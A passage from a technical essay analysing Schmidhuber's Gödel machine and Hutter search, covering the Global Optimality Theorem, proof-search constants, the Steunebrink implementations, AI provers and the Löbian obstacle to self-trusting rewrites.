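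2. It fetches the axioms about the hardware and the initial software, and derives that the new subroutine gives the same results as the old one in half the time.
3. It derives that the machine will use the subroutine far more than 100 times in the rest of its life, and that the time saved will raise the expected reward.
4. It combines these results into a target theorem for a particular moment, say t₁ = 9,000,000, and calls check().
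5. The check takes some time as well. If step 9,000,000 is too close or already past, nothing happens, and the technique has to prove the theorem for a later moment. Otherwise check() sets *switchbit* to 1, which can't be undone, and waits until the clock has passed t₁.
6. *Switchprog* takes control, overwrites the old subroutine and hands control back to p.

The technique only needs to show which utility is higher, so it doesn't have to calculate either one. Schmidhuber thinks this may be easy in such a case, because the time needed to install the subroutine is negligible compared with the time saved by a lifetime of faster searching.

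Stage 3 may be harder than he suggests. Doubling the speed of the search raises the reward only if the search eventually finds another useful rewrite. If there is none, the target theorem is false, so proving it requires a reason to expect that the search will find one. A slightly different rewrite avoids this problem by keeping the search at its old pace and giving the saved time to the policy. The proof then only has to show that more time increases the policy's reward.

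Other rewrites may be much more drastic. The machine could add useful theorems to its axioms to shorten later proofs. It could change the policy to run experiments, if the expected value of what it learns exceeds what it gives up to run them. A machine with a 100-year lifetime might spend the first ten years building faster hardware. If the best it can do is repeat one simple action forever, it may delete the proof searcher to save time. Even so, Schmidhuber points out in a lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, that no rewrite can make the machine compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

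### What the Global Optimality Theorem proves

A program that accepts every improvement it finds can get stuck. It may switch to a mediocre program when a little patience would have led to an excellent one. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to show that the Gödel machine doesn't have this weakness. It applies to any utility function that can be written formally and assumes that the axioms are consistent. If the machine runs a *switchprog* after proving a target theorem, then

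utility of starting this *switchprog* now > utility of waiting for the searcher to produce another one.

The short proof compares the machine's two options, running the present *switchprog* and continuing to search. The value of continuing includes the value of every *switchprog* that the search would later find and run. So if waiting for a better one were worthwhile, the right-hand side of the target theorem would be at least as large as the left, and the machine could not have proved the theorem.

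The theorem restates the inequality that the machine has just proved and adds that what the machine proves is true. That addition requires soundness, which is a stronger condition than the consistency Schmidhuber assumes. The machine still has an advantage over a greedy program, which would compare the new program only with its current policy and leave out the value of further search.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", a term that is easy to misread. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and its current policy earns 2 points per step. It has found program A, which earns 10 points per step and does no more searching. Program B would earn 11, but the searcher would need another 200 steps to find it and prove its value.

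- Switching to A now earns 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 points.
- Waiting for B earns 2 × 200 + 11 × 800 = 9,200 points.
- Running B from the start would earn 11,000 points, but the machine hasn't found B yet.

Switching to A is the right decision, and the target theorem for A is true, even though A is not the best program. Switching is better than waiting because of how long this particular searcher would take to find B.

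If the searcher could find B in 50 steps, waiting would earn 2 × 50 + 11 × 950 = 10,550 points, and the machine could no longer justify switching to A. So a slow searcher makes the requirement easier to meet. If the searcher would never find anything else, any improvement on the current policy is "globally optimal". The theorem holds for every searcher. Elsewhere in the paper, Schmidhuber adds the necessary qualification that a rewrite is the best one relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy.

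The abstract of Schmidhuber (2009), *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, makes the stronger claim that the proof shows it is useless to keep searching for even better rewrites. That doesn't follow, because a version of A that kept the searcher running in the background, without earning any less, could switch to B after 200 steps and earn 10,800 points. The target theorem shows only that the old program shouldn't delay the switch in order to search.

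In the same paper, Schmidhuber also addresses the worry that the first rewrite may replace the proof searcher with one that later makes a destructive change. He answers that utility covers the rest of the machine's life. If a rewrite would lead to ruinous changes later, its utility would be low, and the machine could not prove the target theorem. For the same reason, he thinks the machine needs no separate levels for improving itself, improving how it improves itself, and so on.

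This answer works for total expected utility. But he also writes that the proof shows the rewrite to be good for *all* further self-modifications, and a comparison of expected totals can't show that. A rewrite that brings a large gain may still have the higher expected utility even if it also brings a small chance of a harmful change later.

### How much is further search worth?

To prove a target theorem, the machine has to show that continuing the search is worth less than switching. It therefore needs an upper limit on the value of discoveries it hasn't made yet.

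In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets the greatest possible reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. Its initial policy is AIXItl, Hutter's computable agent, which is still in its very long set-up phase and earns nothing. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever, because no future discovery could earn more than the maximum.

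It is harder if the new program is good but not perfect. Suppose the machine can earn at most 1 point per step and has a million steps left. Its policy earns 0.2 per step, and it has found a program that earns 0.9 but stops searching. Switching is worth 900,000 points. If the machine waits m steps and then finds a perfect program, it earns

0.2 × m + 1 × (1,000,000 − m) points.

This is less than 900,000 only if m is greater than 125,000. Unless the machine has some other limit on what it might find, it has to prove that its searcher won't find a perfect program within the next 125,000 steps. If it ran the searcher for that long to find out, it would have 875,000 steps left and would need to prove the same thing about the next 109,375. To avoid repeating this, it needs a shortcut, such as a proof that every technique capable of finding a perfect program takes too long.

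Fallenstein and Soares (2014) reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a fallback action and a component that suggests alternatives. It accepts a suggestion if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the fallback is to do nothing, the proof compares the suggestion with a simple baseline. If the fallback is to keep using the same procedure to accept future suggestions, the model is essentially a Gödel machine, and Fallenstein and Soares note that the required theorem becomes very difficult to prove.

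A cautious rewrite makes the comparison easier. If the new program keeps the old searcher and changes only the policy, the machine can make much the same discoveries whether it switches or not, so it mainly has to compare the reward it would get under each policy in the meantime. Schmidhuber agrees that limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should set out now and leave the details for later. Even with a limited rewrite, the machine has to show that the changes it makes after the switch will be as good as those it would have made otherwise, which raises the question of whether it can trust its later proofs.

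For the supermarket example, Schmidhuber uses a relaxed target theorem, which replaces ">" with "≥". The machine may then make any change that it can prove does no harm. This makes it easier to justify installing the faster subroutine, because the machine no longer has to prove that a faster search will ever be of benefit, as long as the installation doesn't reduce reward. The machine still has to put a limit on the value of further search, since it must prove that waiting isn't better.

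The relaxed version also has a weaker optimality theorem, which guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting. A machine could therefore swap two equivalent pieces of code and later swap them back, if its utility function doesn't penalize the time this takes. Fallenstein and Soares show that under this criterion an agent can even put off an important task forever, if it trusts its future self to do it.

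### BIOPS, the initial proof searcher

The Gödel machine can start with any proof searcher. Schmidhuber proposes Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), which applies Levin search to proof techniques. It starts with a probability P(w) for every technique w. If the programming language has K instructions, P(w) can be K^(-l(w)), where l(w) is the number of instructions in w. These probabilities are the searcher's bias, and a bias-optimal searcher spends at most a fraction P(w) of its total time on each technique w.

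BIOPS works in phases i = 1, 2, 3, and so on. In phase i, it takes each technique with P(w) ≥ 2^-i in turn and does two things:

1. It runs w for at most 2^i × P(w) steps.
2. It undoes whatever w has written to the working memory, so that the next technique has a clean start.

For example, suppose the language has 16 instructions, and a technique of five instructions writes a useful proof of 10,000 bits in 10,000 steps. The technique's probability is 16^-5 = 2^-20, or about one in a million. In phase 34 it may run for 2^14 = 16,384 steps, which is enough. All the phases through phase 34 take at most about 34 billion steps, or perhaps twice that with the undoing. A modern processor could do this in under a minute if each step were one machine instruction. A search through all proofs in order of length would first have to try almost 2^10,000 shorter strings.

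In general, suppose that some technique w can prove a whole family of theorems and needs f(k) steps for a theorem of difficulty k. BIOPS then needs at most

O(f(k)/P(w)) steps.

Since P(w) doesn't depend on k, this is O(f(k)), and BIOPS is asymptotically optimal. The factor 1/P(w) is the same hidden constant as in Levin search. It is about a million in the example, and each additional instruction multiplies it by 16.

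Schmidhuber states that the bound requires w to work equally well whenever it starts. This is a serious restriction for a Gödel machine because proof techniques may read the current state and every target theorem refers to a particular moment. A technique that would have succeeded early in the run may fail by the time BIOPS gives it enough steps.

The machine starts with BIOPS but can also use it to search for proofs about BIOPS itself. It may replace BIOPS as soon as it can prove that a replacement is worthwhile. Schmidhuber argues that the limits of O()-optimality need not matter after the first such rewrite. They still apply fully before it, because the machine has to find that rewrite with the original searcher.

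### Reusing earlier proof techniques

If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the machine can use its experience in the next search. For this, Schmidhuber turns to his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, which solves a series of problems one after another. Whenever a program succeeds, OOPS freezes it, so that later programs can read, call or copy it but can't change it. For each new problem, OOPS divides its time as follows:

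- Half goes to programs that begin with the most recently frozen program and continue from there.
- Half goes to fresh programs, which may also use any of the frozen ones.

A program can change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, and so alter the search as it proceeds. In the Gödel machine, the programs are proof techniques, and each new problem is to prove another target theorem.

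Schmidhuber shows that, even with this reuse, OOPS is at most about 8 times slower than an ideal searcher with the same bias. Dividing the time in half slows the search by a factor of 2, repeatedly doubling the time limit by another factor of 2, and restoring the memory after each test by at most 2 more. The possible gain from reuse is much larger, because a program that calls a frozen one can be very short.

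Schmidhuber tested OOPS on a sequence of 60 problems. In the first 30, it had to write n 1s followed by n 2s, for each n from 1 to 30. It found a general solution in about 0.3 days on an ordinary personal computer. The other 30 problems were Towers of Hanoi puzzles, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days, OOPS found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks up to 30. The shortest solution for 30 disks takes more than a billion moves.

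A program that calls itself can solve both kinds of problem, although they seem unrelated. OOPS used part of what it had found in the first series to change its instruction probabilities, which made the search for the Hanoi program about 1,000 times faster. The experiment shows that reuse can save a lot of time when the problems come in a helpful order. It involved no theorem proving, because OOPS could test each solution by running it. Schmidhuber expects useful code to become harder to find as the number of frozen programs grows.

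### Four differences from Hutter search

Schmidhuber lists four differences between the Gödel machine and Hutter's two methods, Hutter search and AIXItl. The most important is that the Gödel machine can improve its own proof searcher. Schmidhuber says the slowdown in Hutter's methods is typically far more than 10^1000, but he claims only that nothing *in principle* prevents a Gödel machine from reducing it. A particular machine will do so only if its original searcher finds a suitable proof within the machine's lifetime.

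The Gödel machine is also more general than Hutter search or AIXItl, because its designer can choose any formal utility function and any formal assumptions about the world. Hutter search computes a specified function and can't maximise expected reward. AIXItl can, but it is built for that one goal, and it assumes that a program can enumerate the possible environments. If the designer of a Gödel machine chooses weak assumptions about the world, however, the machine may be able to prove little.

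Schmidhuber also objects that Hutter search proves more than it needs to. A Gödel machine needs to prove only what affects its utility. But that includes a comparison with its own future behaviour, which may be harder to prove than the correctness of a program for factoring numbers.

The last difference concerns the optimality theorems. Hutter's theorem depends on how his algorithm divides its time among fixed processes. Schmidhuber writes that the Global Optimality Theorem depends on the absence of any fixed software, but his short proof doesn't use that condition. The proof would also work for a machine that could rewrite its policy but not its searcher, because the value of waiting would still include all later rewrites.

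The two theorems also give different guarantees. Hutter's theorem limits the total running time on every input, relative to every program that has the necessary proofs. The Global Optimality Theorem applies only when the machine makes a rewrite, and it doesn't limit how long the machine takes to make one. A Gödel machine that never proves a target theorem still meets this guarantee, and it keeps running its initial policy with part of its time.

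A designer can combine the two guarantees by using Hutter search as the initial policy. If the search gets half of the machine's time, it takes twice as long, so Hutter's factor of 5 becomes 10 and the added constants double. The machine keeps this weaker guarantee until it proves that a rewrite is better.

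## Do the hidden constants make the guarantees useless?

Hutter proved that Hutter search takes at most five times as long as any competing program with the necessary proofs, plus some extra time that hardly grows with the input. Most of this extra time is in the constant c_p, which covers the search for the proof. Hutter admits that c_p "somewhat spoils" the practical use of his algorithm, and he calls his bounds on the constants tremendous, but he doesn't work out an example.

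### The cost of a short proof

For a proof of l bits, c_p is 40 × 2^(l+1) × O(l²), where O(l²) is the time it takes to check one candidate. The factor hidden in this O() depends on the formal system and the machine. If it is 1, a proof of 100 bits gives

c_p = 40 × 2^101 × 100² ≈ 10^36 steps.

The largest supercomputers carry out roughly 10^18 operations a second. At one step per operation, 10^36 steps take 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c_p is about 10^309 steps. Faster hardware helps very little, because each additional bit more than doubles the number of steps. A computer a thousand times as fast can reach proofs only about ten bits longer.

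A hundred bits is also unrealistically short for a proof. The last line of the proof contains the program p and its time bound t, so the proof must be longer than both combined. If Strassen's method and its time bound fit into 200 characters of eight bits each, this line alone has 1,600 bits, and c_p is about 10^490. Schmidhuber puts the slowdown of such methods at far more than 10^1000, and c_p already reaches 10^1000 with a proof of about 3,300 bits, or 410 characters.

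The formula for c_p is an upper bound, and the true overhead may be much lower. Most strings of symbols contain an error in their first line, so a checker can reject them in a few steps. But process A must still check about 2^100 shorter strings before it reaches a 100-bit proof, and it gets only a tenth of the machine's time. Even at one step per string, this takes 10^31 steps, or 400,000 years on the supercomputer. A searcher that generated only valid proofs would examine fewer candidates, but their number would still grow exponentially with length.

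### The break-even size for matrix multiplication

Schoolbook matrix multiplication takes almost 2n³ steps. If a user gives it to Hutter search as p*, the theorem guarantees no saving until 2n³ exceeds c_p, even if the faster method takes no time. With a 100-bit proof, this happens when n is about 8 × 10^11. Each matrix then has about 6 × 10^23 entries, roughly the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon.

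| Length of proof | c_p in steps | Time at 10^18 steps a second | Break-even size n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 2 × 10^20 | 4 minutes | 5 million |
| 75 bits | 2 × 10^28 | 540 years | 2 billion |
| 100 bits | 10^36 | 32 billion years | 800 billion |
| 1,000 bits | 10^309 | more than 10^283 years | about 10^103 |

On smaller matrices, Hutter search runs the schoolbook method the user already had, but more slowly, because it loses some time to restarts and to the other two processes. A user who supplied only a formal specification is worse off, because Hutter search has no program to run until it finds a proof.

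Large constants also affect algorithms that people design by hand. In 2002 Hutter wrote that nobody used Strassen's method in practice, because its constant was so large that the cubic method was faster at every practical size. He ends his paper by asking whether searching for asymptotically fastest programs typically produces programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. His examples suggest that it does, but he says the reason might be "our inability to do better".

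### Paying for the search once

The most obvious defence of Hutter search is that the c_p steps are needed only once if the user keeps process A's list of programs. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 2 × 10^12 steps. Even if a faster method took no time at all, the user would have to multiply 5 × 10^23 pairs of matrices to save as many steps as a search of 10^36 steps used.

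In general, the search saves as much computing time as it uses only if the old program would have used at least that much. Reusing the list lets the user reach that total over many ordinary inputs instead of a single enormous one, but doesn't lower it.

Users could also share a single proof search, because the list of all proofs in a formal system is the same for every problem. The search would keep a separate list of programs for each problem. It would still have to run for 10^36 steps to reach the 100-bit proofs.

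For problems without a time bound that is quick to compute, the constant d_p also multiplies the whole running time. The program t that counts the steps of p must contain p, so if p has 100 bits, the two together have at least about 200, and d_p is at least about 40 × 2^200, or 6 × 10^61. This factor applies again to every new input.

### Shorter proofs and better provers

Levin search also has an enormous constant, but people have used it to solve some fairly difficult machine learning problems. Hutter expects that his own theorem could be similarly useful "when handled with care".

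Such searches can succeed if the programming language allows a very short solution. The equivalent for Hutter search would be a formal system with very short proofs of useful theorems. By the formula for c_p, a personal computer that does 10^10 steps a second can reach proofs of 33 bits in a day, and the supercomputer can reach proofs of 58 bits, or about seven characters. Designers could make some proofs this short by adding powerful theorems to the axioms and giving each a short code, but they would first have to know which theorems the search would need, and prove them.

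Hutter also mentions a more speculative idea, using "holographic" proofs, which are written in a special form that can be checked exponentially faster in some circumstances. He thinks they would reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms, but this seems too optimistic for c_p. Faster checking reduces the time spent on each candidate proof, but not the number of candidates. Even if every check took a single step, the formula would still give 40 × 2^101, or about 10^32, steps for a 100-bit proof.

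His more practical suggestion is to replace blind enumeration with a proper theorem prover, perhaps for a limited class of problems. A user can do this without giving up the guarantee. Suppose process A spends half its time on enumeration and the other half on the prover. Enumeration takes twice as long as before, so c_p at most doubles. The prover gets 5% of the machine's time. If it would need time T to find the proof with the whole machine to itself, A has the proof after 20 × T. The derivation of Theorem 1 multiplies this delay by 4, so the cost of the proof search is

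at most 80 × T.

Enumeration is then only a fallback, and the time a good prover takes matters more in practice. No theorem gives a useful general upper limit on that time, and none shows that it must be anywhere near 10^36 steps.

### Can a Gödel machine remove its own slowness?

Schmidhuber's answer to the problem of hidden constants is that a Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher with a faster one. But the original searcher has to find the first rewrite.

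If that searcher is BIOPS, its running time includes the factor 1/P(w), where P(w) is the initial probability of the successful proof technique. In the earlier example, with 16 instructions in the language and 10,000 steps to write the proof, BIOPS running on the supercomputer finds a 15-instruction technique within about 10 hours. A 20-instruction technique could take up to about 1,250 years, and a 25-instruction technique up to 1.3 billion years.

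The machine could start with an easy rewrite and use the gain to find harder ones, but small gains in speed bring only slightly longer techniques within reach. Doubling the searcher's speed halves the time to the next discovery, while one more instruction in the required technique multiplies that time by 16. Even a thousandfold gain, such as OOPS achieved by adjusting its instruction probabilities, offsets only two and a half more instructions. A rewrite that makes useful techniques much more probable would help far more, since it would act on 1/P(w) directly, but the machine has to find that rewrite first.

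Designers can raise P(w) before the machine starts. For example, if they include a good theorem prover in the initial software and let techniques call it with one instruction, a very short technique might be enough. The size of the constant therefore depends on how much work the designers have already done, and a Gödel machine that starts with almost no knowledge is in much the same position as Hutter search.

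There may also be no provable improvement to find. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given nontrivial property. Schmidhuber considers the objection that only trivial improvements might therefore be provable. He replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. This answers the objection about decidability, but going through every possible event may still take far longer than the machine's life. Schmidhuber thinks that people usually don't know in advance whether a provable improvement exists, and that a Gödel machine can do the research for them.

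### What Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built

Self-modifying code was once a popular way to save expensive memory, but programmers mostly gave it up because it caused so many errors. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) describes an effort to build a machine that reasons about such changes before making them. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier full implementation. They had a virtual machine (a program that acts as a computer for other programs) and a language in which a running program could inspect and change itself.

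Their work exposed some gaps in the original design:

- The utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, but it doesn't explain how to get from the program's instructions to those future steps.
- The target theorem mentions *switchbit* but not *switchprog*, the program that it is supposed to justify.
- It isn't obvious how the machine's state encodes the environment, the rewards and the length of its life.

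They closed these gaps with continuations. A continuation is an explicit record of what a program will do next. For instance, it may state that the program will run A, then run B, and then run either C or D, depending on the result of B. The revised utility function takes a state s and a continuation c:

u(s, c) = expected reward in s + expected utility of the state and continuation that follow the next instruction.

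The calculation ends when no instructions remain. Most instructions have only one possible result and bring no reward, so in most steps the function simply passes to the next state. The revised target theorem is

u(s, {wait until t, then run *switchprog*}) > u(s, {continue as usual}).

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to search for such a theorem. A machine can start from axioms and derive theorems until one has the right form, as in the original design. It can also start from a proposed rewrite and work as follows:

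1. The searcher writes a candidate *switchprog*, for example by applying an optimisation that compilers use.
2. It chooses a time t that leaves enough time for the evaluation.
3. It copies the machine's state and follows both continuations in the copy.
4. If it can show before time t that switching is better, the machine switches. Otherwise the searcher tries another candidate.

This begins with plausible changes, which clearly improves on listing proofs in order of length. But the searcher can't follow both continuations to the end, because that would take at least as long as the machine's remaining lifetime. It needs a shorter argument that one is better, and finding such arguments was also the hard part of the original design.

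The virtual machine wasn't strictly necessary. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber point out that the Gödel machine can also run, though slowly, inside two nested copies of an interpreter for the language Scheme that is itself written in Scheme. They eventually wanted to use assembly language, the readable form of a processor's own instructions, so that the machine could work with any compiled problem solver. Programs at this level can already read and change their own code, but the designers would have to write axioms for the processor's entire instruction set.

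Adding a proof searcher to an existing problem solver takes little from the solver, even if the chance of a useful proof is small, because the searcher can manage with a small share of the processing time. Reducing its share from 50% to 1% makes it 50 times slower, but shortens the longest techniques it can reach by less than one and a half instructions. This is a better defence than the one given for calling the addition "always harmless", which is that a computer twice as fast makes up for a searcher that takes 50% of the time, but the owner of the faster computer could give all of it to the solver.

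The same two researchers later published a chapter in a 2012 book. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, Wang and Goertzel summarise that work as a formal model that is theoretically optimal under certain assumptions, and they mention no working system.

In his 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink explained how his system, Sleight, avoids an infinite regress. If a program can change the interpreter that runs it, that interpreter seems to need its own interpreter, and so on. Sleight uses a single interpreter with a stack of saved interpreter states. It moves up a level by taking a state from the stack and down a level by adding one.

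The proofs were still missing. Besides the unfinished description of the system's rules and the untested theorem provers, Steunebrink mentioned possible difficulties from Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. He was "not too optimistic" about programming an ultimate algorithm, starting it and waiting. He was also working on a different kind of self-growing system, and expected that people would have to teach, test and correct such systems as they grew.

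None of these accounts describes a rewrite that a machine proved useful and then carried out. The work ran into difficulties well before running times on the scale of the age of the universe became relevant. Later researchers mostly changed the requirement for a proof. Of the self-improving systems that *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists as related work, only the Gödel machine accepts a rewrite based on a formal proof. The coding agents on the list, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on test results.

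### What AI provers change

Enumeration tries every string because it has no method for picking out the promising ones. Mathematicians, and AI systems trained on their proofs, mostly try promising ideas, so they can find much longer proofs.

At 3,000 characters a page, a 100-page proof contains 2.4 million bits. A blind search for it would take more than 10^700,000 steps, yet mathematicians publish proofs of this length. The formula for c_p therefore doesn't indicate how long other methods take to produce a proof.

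Checking a proof of this length is still fast. Hutter's estimate of l² steps comes to about 6 × 10^12, or roughly ten minutes on the personal computer. This is why Hutter search can use an AI prover that often makes mistakes. Faulty proofs waste time, but the checker rejects them, so they can't put a wrong program on the list.

If an AI prover using the whole machine could find Hutter search's required proof in ten days, the bound of 80 × T would be 800 days, compared with 32 billion years for enumerating proofs up to 100 bits. The prover accounts for only ten of those days, and a schedule that gave it more than 5% of the machine would reduce the total.

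Process A has to come up with a program and its time bound, not just prove a theorem that somebody has already stated. OpenAI's 2026 matrix multiplication algorithm is this kind of result, since it was a new method with a better proved bound. So an AI system may well be able to do process A's job for problems with a precise specification.

But if it can, the rest of Hutter search loses much of its purpose. Hutter notes that his algorithm is of no real use when the fastest program is already known, because one can run that program directly. A user with an AI prover can ask for a faster program and a proof, check the proof, and delete the old program. The three processes would still be useful for deciding how long to keep looking.

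A Gödel machine needs a different kind of theorem. Someone first has to describe the hardware, software, environment and goal in formal terms, which Steunebrink hadn't finished doing. If the prover is a neural network, its code and all its parameters are part of the software. The machine must then prove that switching now is better than letting this network continue to search, so it needs a limit on what the network might find.

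A stronger prover makes this limit harder to establish. In the earlier example, a machine that had found a good but imperfect program could justify switching only if its searcher would not find a perfect one within the next 125,000 steps. This may be easy to prove when the searcher is still working through 30-bit strings, but it is much harder when the searcher can find proofs millions of bits long.

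The cautious rewrites that keep the old searcher are the best candidates for an AI prover. If a change makes a subroutine faster without changing its output, the proof is mostly about code. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's compiler optimisations are of this kind. Such changes could save a lot of wasted time without requiring any assumptions about the outside world.

Most changes that people want in a learning system alter its output. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that it is hard to prove a change raises utility when the only evidence of a system's performance is noisy observation. If a coding agent adopts a new way of deciding which file to edit, the benefit depends on which bugs its users bring to it. A prover can work that out only from axioms about those bugs, and nobody knows how to write those axioms.

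## Can a machine prove that its own rewrite is trustworthy?

Schmidhuber expects that a Gödel machine will often keep its proof searcher when it rewrites itself, perhaps with some faster subroutines. The rewritten machine then looks for further proofs and acts on them. The original machine can't check those proofs in advance, because it leaves the search for them to the rewritten machine. It therefore needs a general reason to believe that whatever the rewritten machine proves will lead to good actions.

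Someone who believes the axioms of a mathematical system and accepts its rules of inference has reason to trust whatever it proves. A machine that accepts only what it can prove in a formal system can't draw the same conclusion about that system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor similar to itself, which can approve another, and so on. The Löbian obstacle, named after the logician Martin Löb, stops the most obvious kind of proof-based agent from tiling.

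### One parent and one successor

Fallenstein and Soares work through the simplest case with a model in which a successor is just another part of the environment, and the parent agent has to prove that the successor will behave well. Models such as AIXI instead assume that later versions of an agent will keep maximising expected utility.

As before, their agent takes its default action unless it can prove that another is at least as good. The parent does its proofs in a formal system T. It is now considering building a successor of the same design, which reasons in a system T′ and has its own default actions. The parent could argue as follows:

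1. Whatever the successor observes, it either takes its default action or has a proof in T′ that another action is at least as good.
2. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good, then it is.
3. So the successor always does at least as well as it would by taking its default action.
4. A successor that always took its default action would do at least as well as the parent's own default.
5. So building the successor is at least as good as the parent's default.

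The parent can prove line 1 from the successor's code. Line 4 is an assumption about the environment and the two defaults. Fallenstein and Soares suppose that T proves it. Lines 3 and 5 follow from the others.

That leaves line 2. If parent and successor use the same system, the parent has to prove in T that T's own proofs are trustworthy. Löb's theorem shows when it can do this. Write □φ for "T proves φ". For any formal system T with enough arithmetic,

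if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

In other words, T can vouch for its proofs of a statement only if it already proves the statement.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add the axiom "not φ" to T. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove φ. It can also prove that if T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T causes a contradiction, T proves φ.

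The parent can't predict which actions the successor will find proofs for, so line 2 has to cover every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action, however absurd, is at least as good as the successor's default. If line 2 covers all statements, not just those about actions, T also proves 0 = 1.

A parent with a consistent system therefore can't prove line 2, and the argument fails even if the successor is an exact copy of the parent. The parent may still be able to approve a successor that runs a fixed program, or one with so few possible actions that the parent can check each one, but it has no reason to trust proofs that it hasn't seen.

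### What the obstacle means for a Gödel machine

Schmidhuber responds to the worry about destructive later rewrites by saying that a target theorem already takes their effects into account. He is right about what a target theorem means, but the Löbian obstacle concerns whether the machine can prove one.

Suppose a rewrite doubles the speed of the proof searcher. Later rewrites will then happen sooner, which is an advantage only if they are good. To prove that they will be good, the machine needs something like line 2. The Global Optimality Theorem doesn't help, because it applies only once the machine has proved a target theorem.

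A rewrite that changes only the policy may avoid the problem. If the machine would make the same later rewrites at the same times whether or not it switches, it can leave them out of the comparison without proving that they are good. But proof techniques can read the machine's memory, so a change to the policy may affect what the searcher finds, and the machine would have to prove that it doesn't.

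### The button that nobody presses

Adding line 2 to the system as an axiom would make the system inconsistent, for the reasons above, even though logicians know how to construct a system with an axiom about its own proofs. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an example that requires almost no formal logic.

An agent wants a button to be pressed, no matter when. At every step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

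In the procrastination paradox, an agent that needs a button to be pressed at some point considers doing nothing now. At the next step, it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. If it trusts its later proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it need not press it now. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

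An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does better because it can't trust its later proofs. It has no proof that its later self will press the button, so it takes its default action, which in this example is to press it now. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the paradox. A designer who removes the obstacle carelessly brings the paradox back.

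The paradox arises only if the agent has an unlimited future. If the agent must press the button by step 100, it may delay until then, but at step 100 it has no later self to rely on and has to press it.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. No system has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅.

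After seven rewrites, the last successor reasons in T₀ and can't use this argument again. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but the designer still has to fix the maximum in advance. Each successor also has fewer axioms than its parent, even though the rewrites are meant to be improvements. Finally, someone has to believe that the whole series is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares derive its consistency from an additional axiom of set theory, the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a very large infinite number).

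They also report a more promising result, an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each vouches for the next. An agent can move along this sequence forever. However, each system vouches for the next only on statements of the form

for every number k, ψ(k),

where a computer can check ψ(k) for any particular k. If the environment is computable, "the machine has not destroyed the world by step k" is a suitable ψ. A promise to press a button eventually is different, because it claims that some suitable step exists. The limited trust therefore doesn't cover the promise that causes the procrastination paradox.

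Comparisons of expected reward can be put into the required form if later rewards count for less. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent multiplies the reward at step 1 by 1/2, at step 2 by 1/4, at step 3 by 1/8 and so on. After M steps, all remaining rewards together can add at most 2^-M. Action A is then at least as good as action B exactly when, for all M and N,

(A's weighted reward in the first M steps) + 2^-M ≥ (B's weighted reward in the first N steps).

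For any particular M and N, this is a finite calculation if the expected rewards are computable. So the agent can justify an unlimited number of rewrites, but its designer has to choose a discounted utility function and a model of the world that make such calculations possible.

Another idea is to replace certainty with high probability. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in 2013, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it runs into almost the same procrastination paradox. The argument about the button still works if the agent has enough trust in its later reasoning, even without certainty.

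Probability can still help with ordinary prediction errors. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of undated research notes, considers an agent that can't predict its future choices exactly. An error in the prediction carries over to the final result without growing. Tiling also requires the error to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, whichever modifications it makes.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments described by causal graphs, diagrams of how events influence one another. The graphs need a specific structure, so the designer has to know quite a lot about the agent's world.

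A Gödel machine with a known, finite life has one more way out. It can't write a proof longer than its life allows, so the present machine needs to trust only proofs of up to some number N of symbols. For every statement φ, T can prove

if φ has a proof in T of at most N symbols, then φ.

If φ has such a proof, T proves φ, and the whole statement follows. If it doesn't, T can prove that by checking every string of up to N symbols. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns proofs of any length. But checking every string means doing the successor's search before approving the successor. Logicians know shorter arguments for claims of this type, but these also get longer as N grows. A machine with a finite life can therefore get past the Löbian obstacle if it has enough computing time.

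### Consistent but wrong

The Global Optimality Theorem assumes only that the machine's axioms are consistent, but a consistent system can prove a false target theorem.

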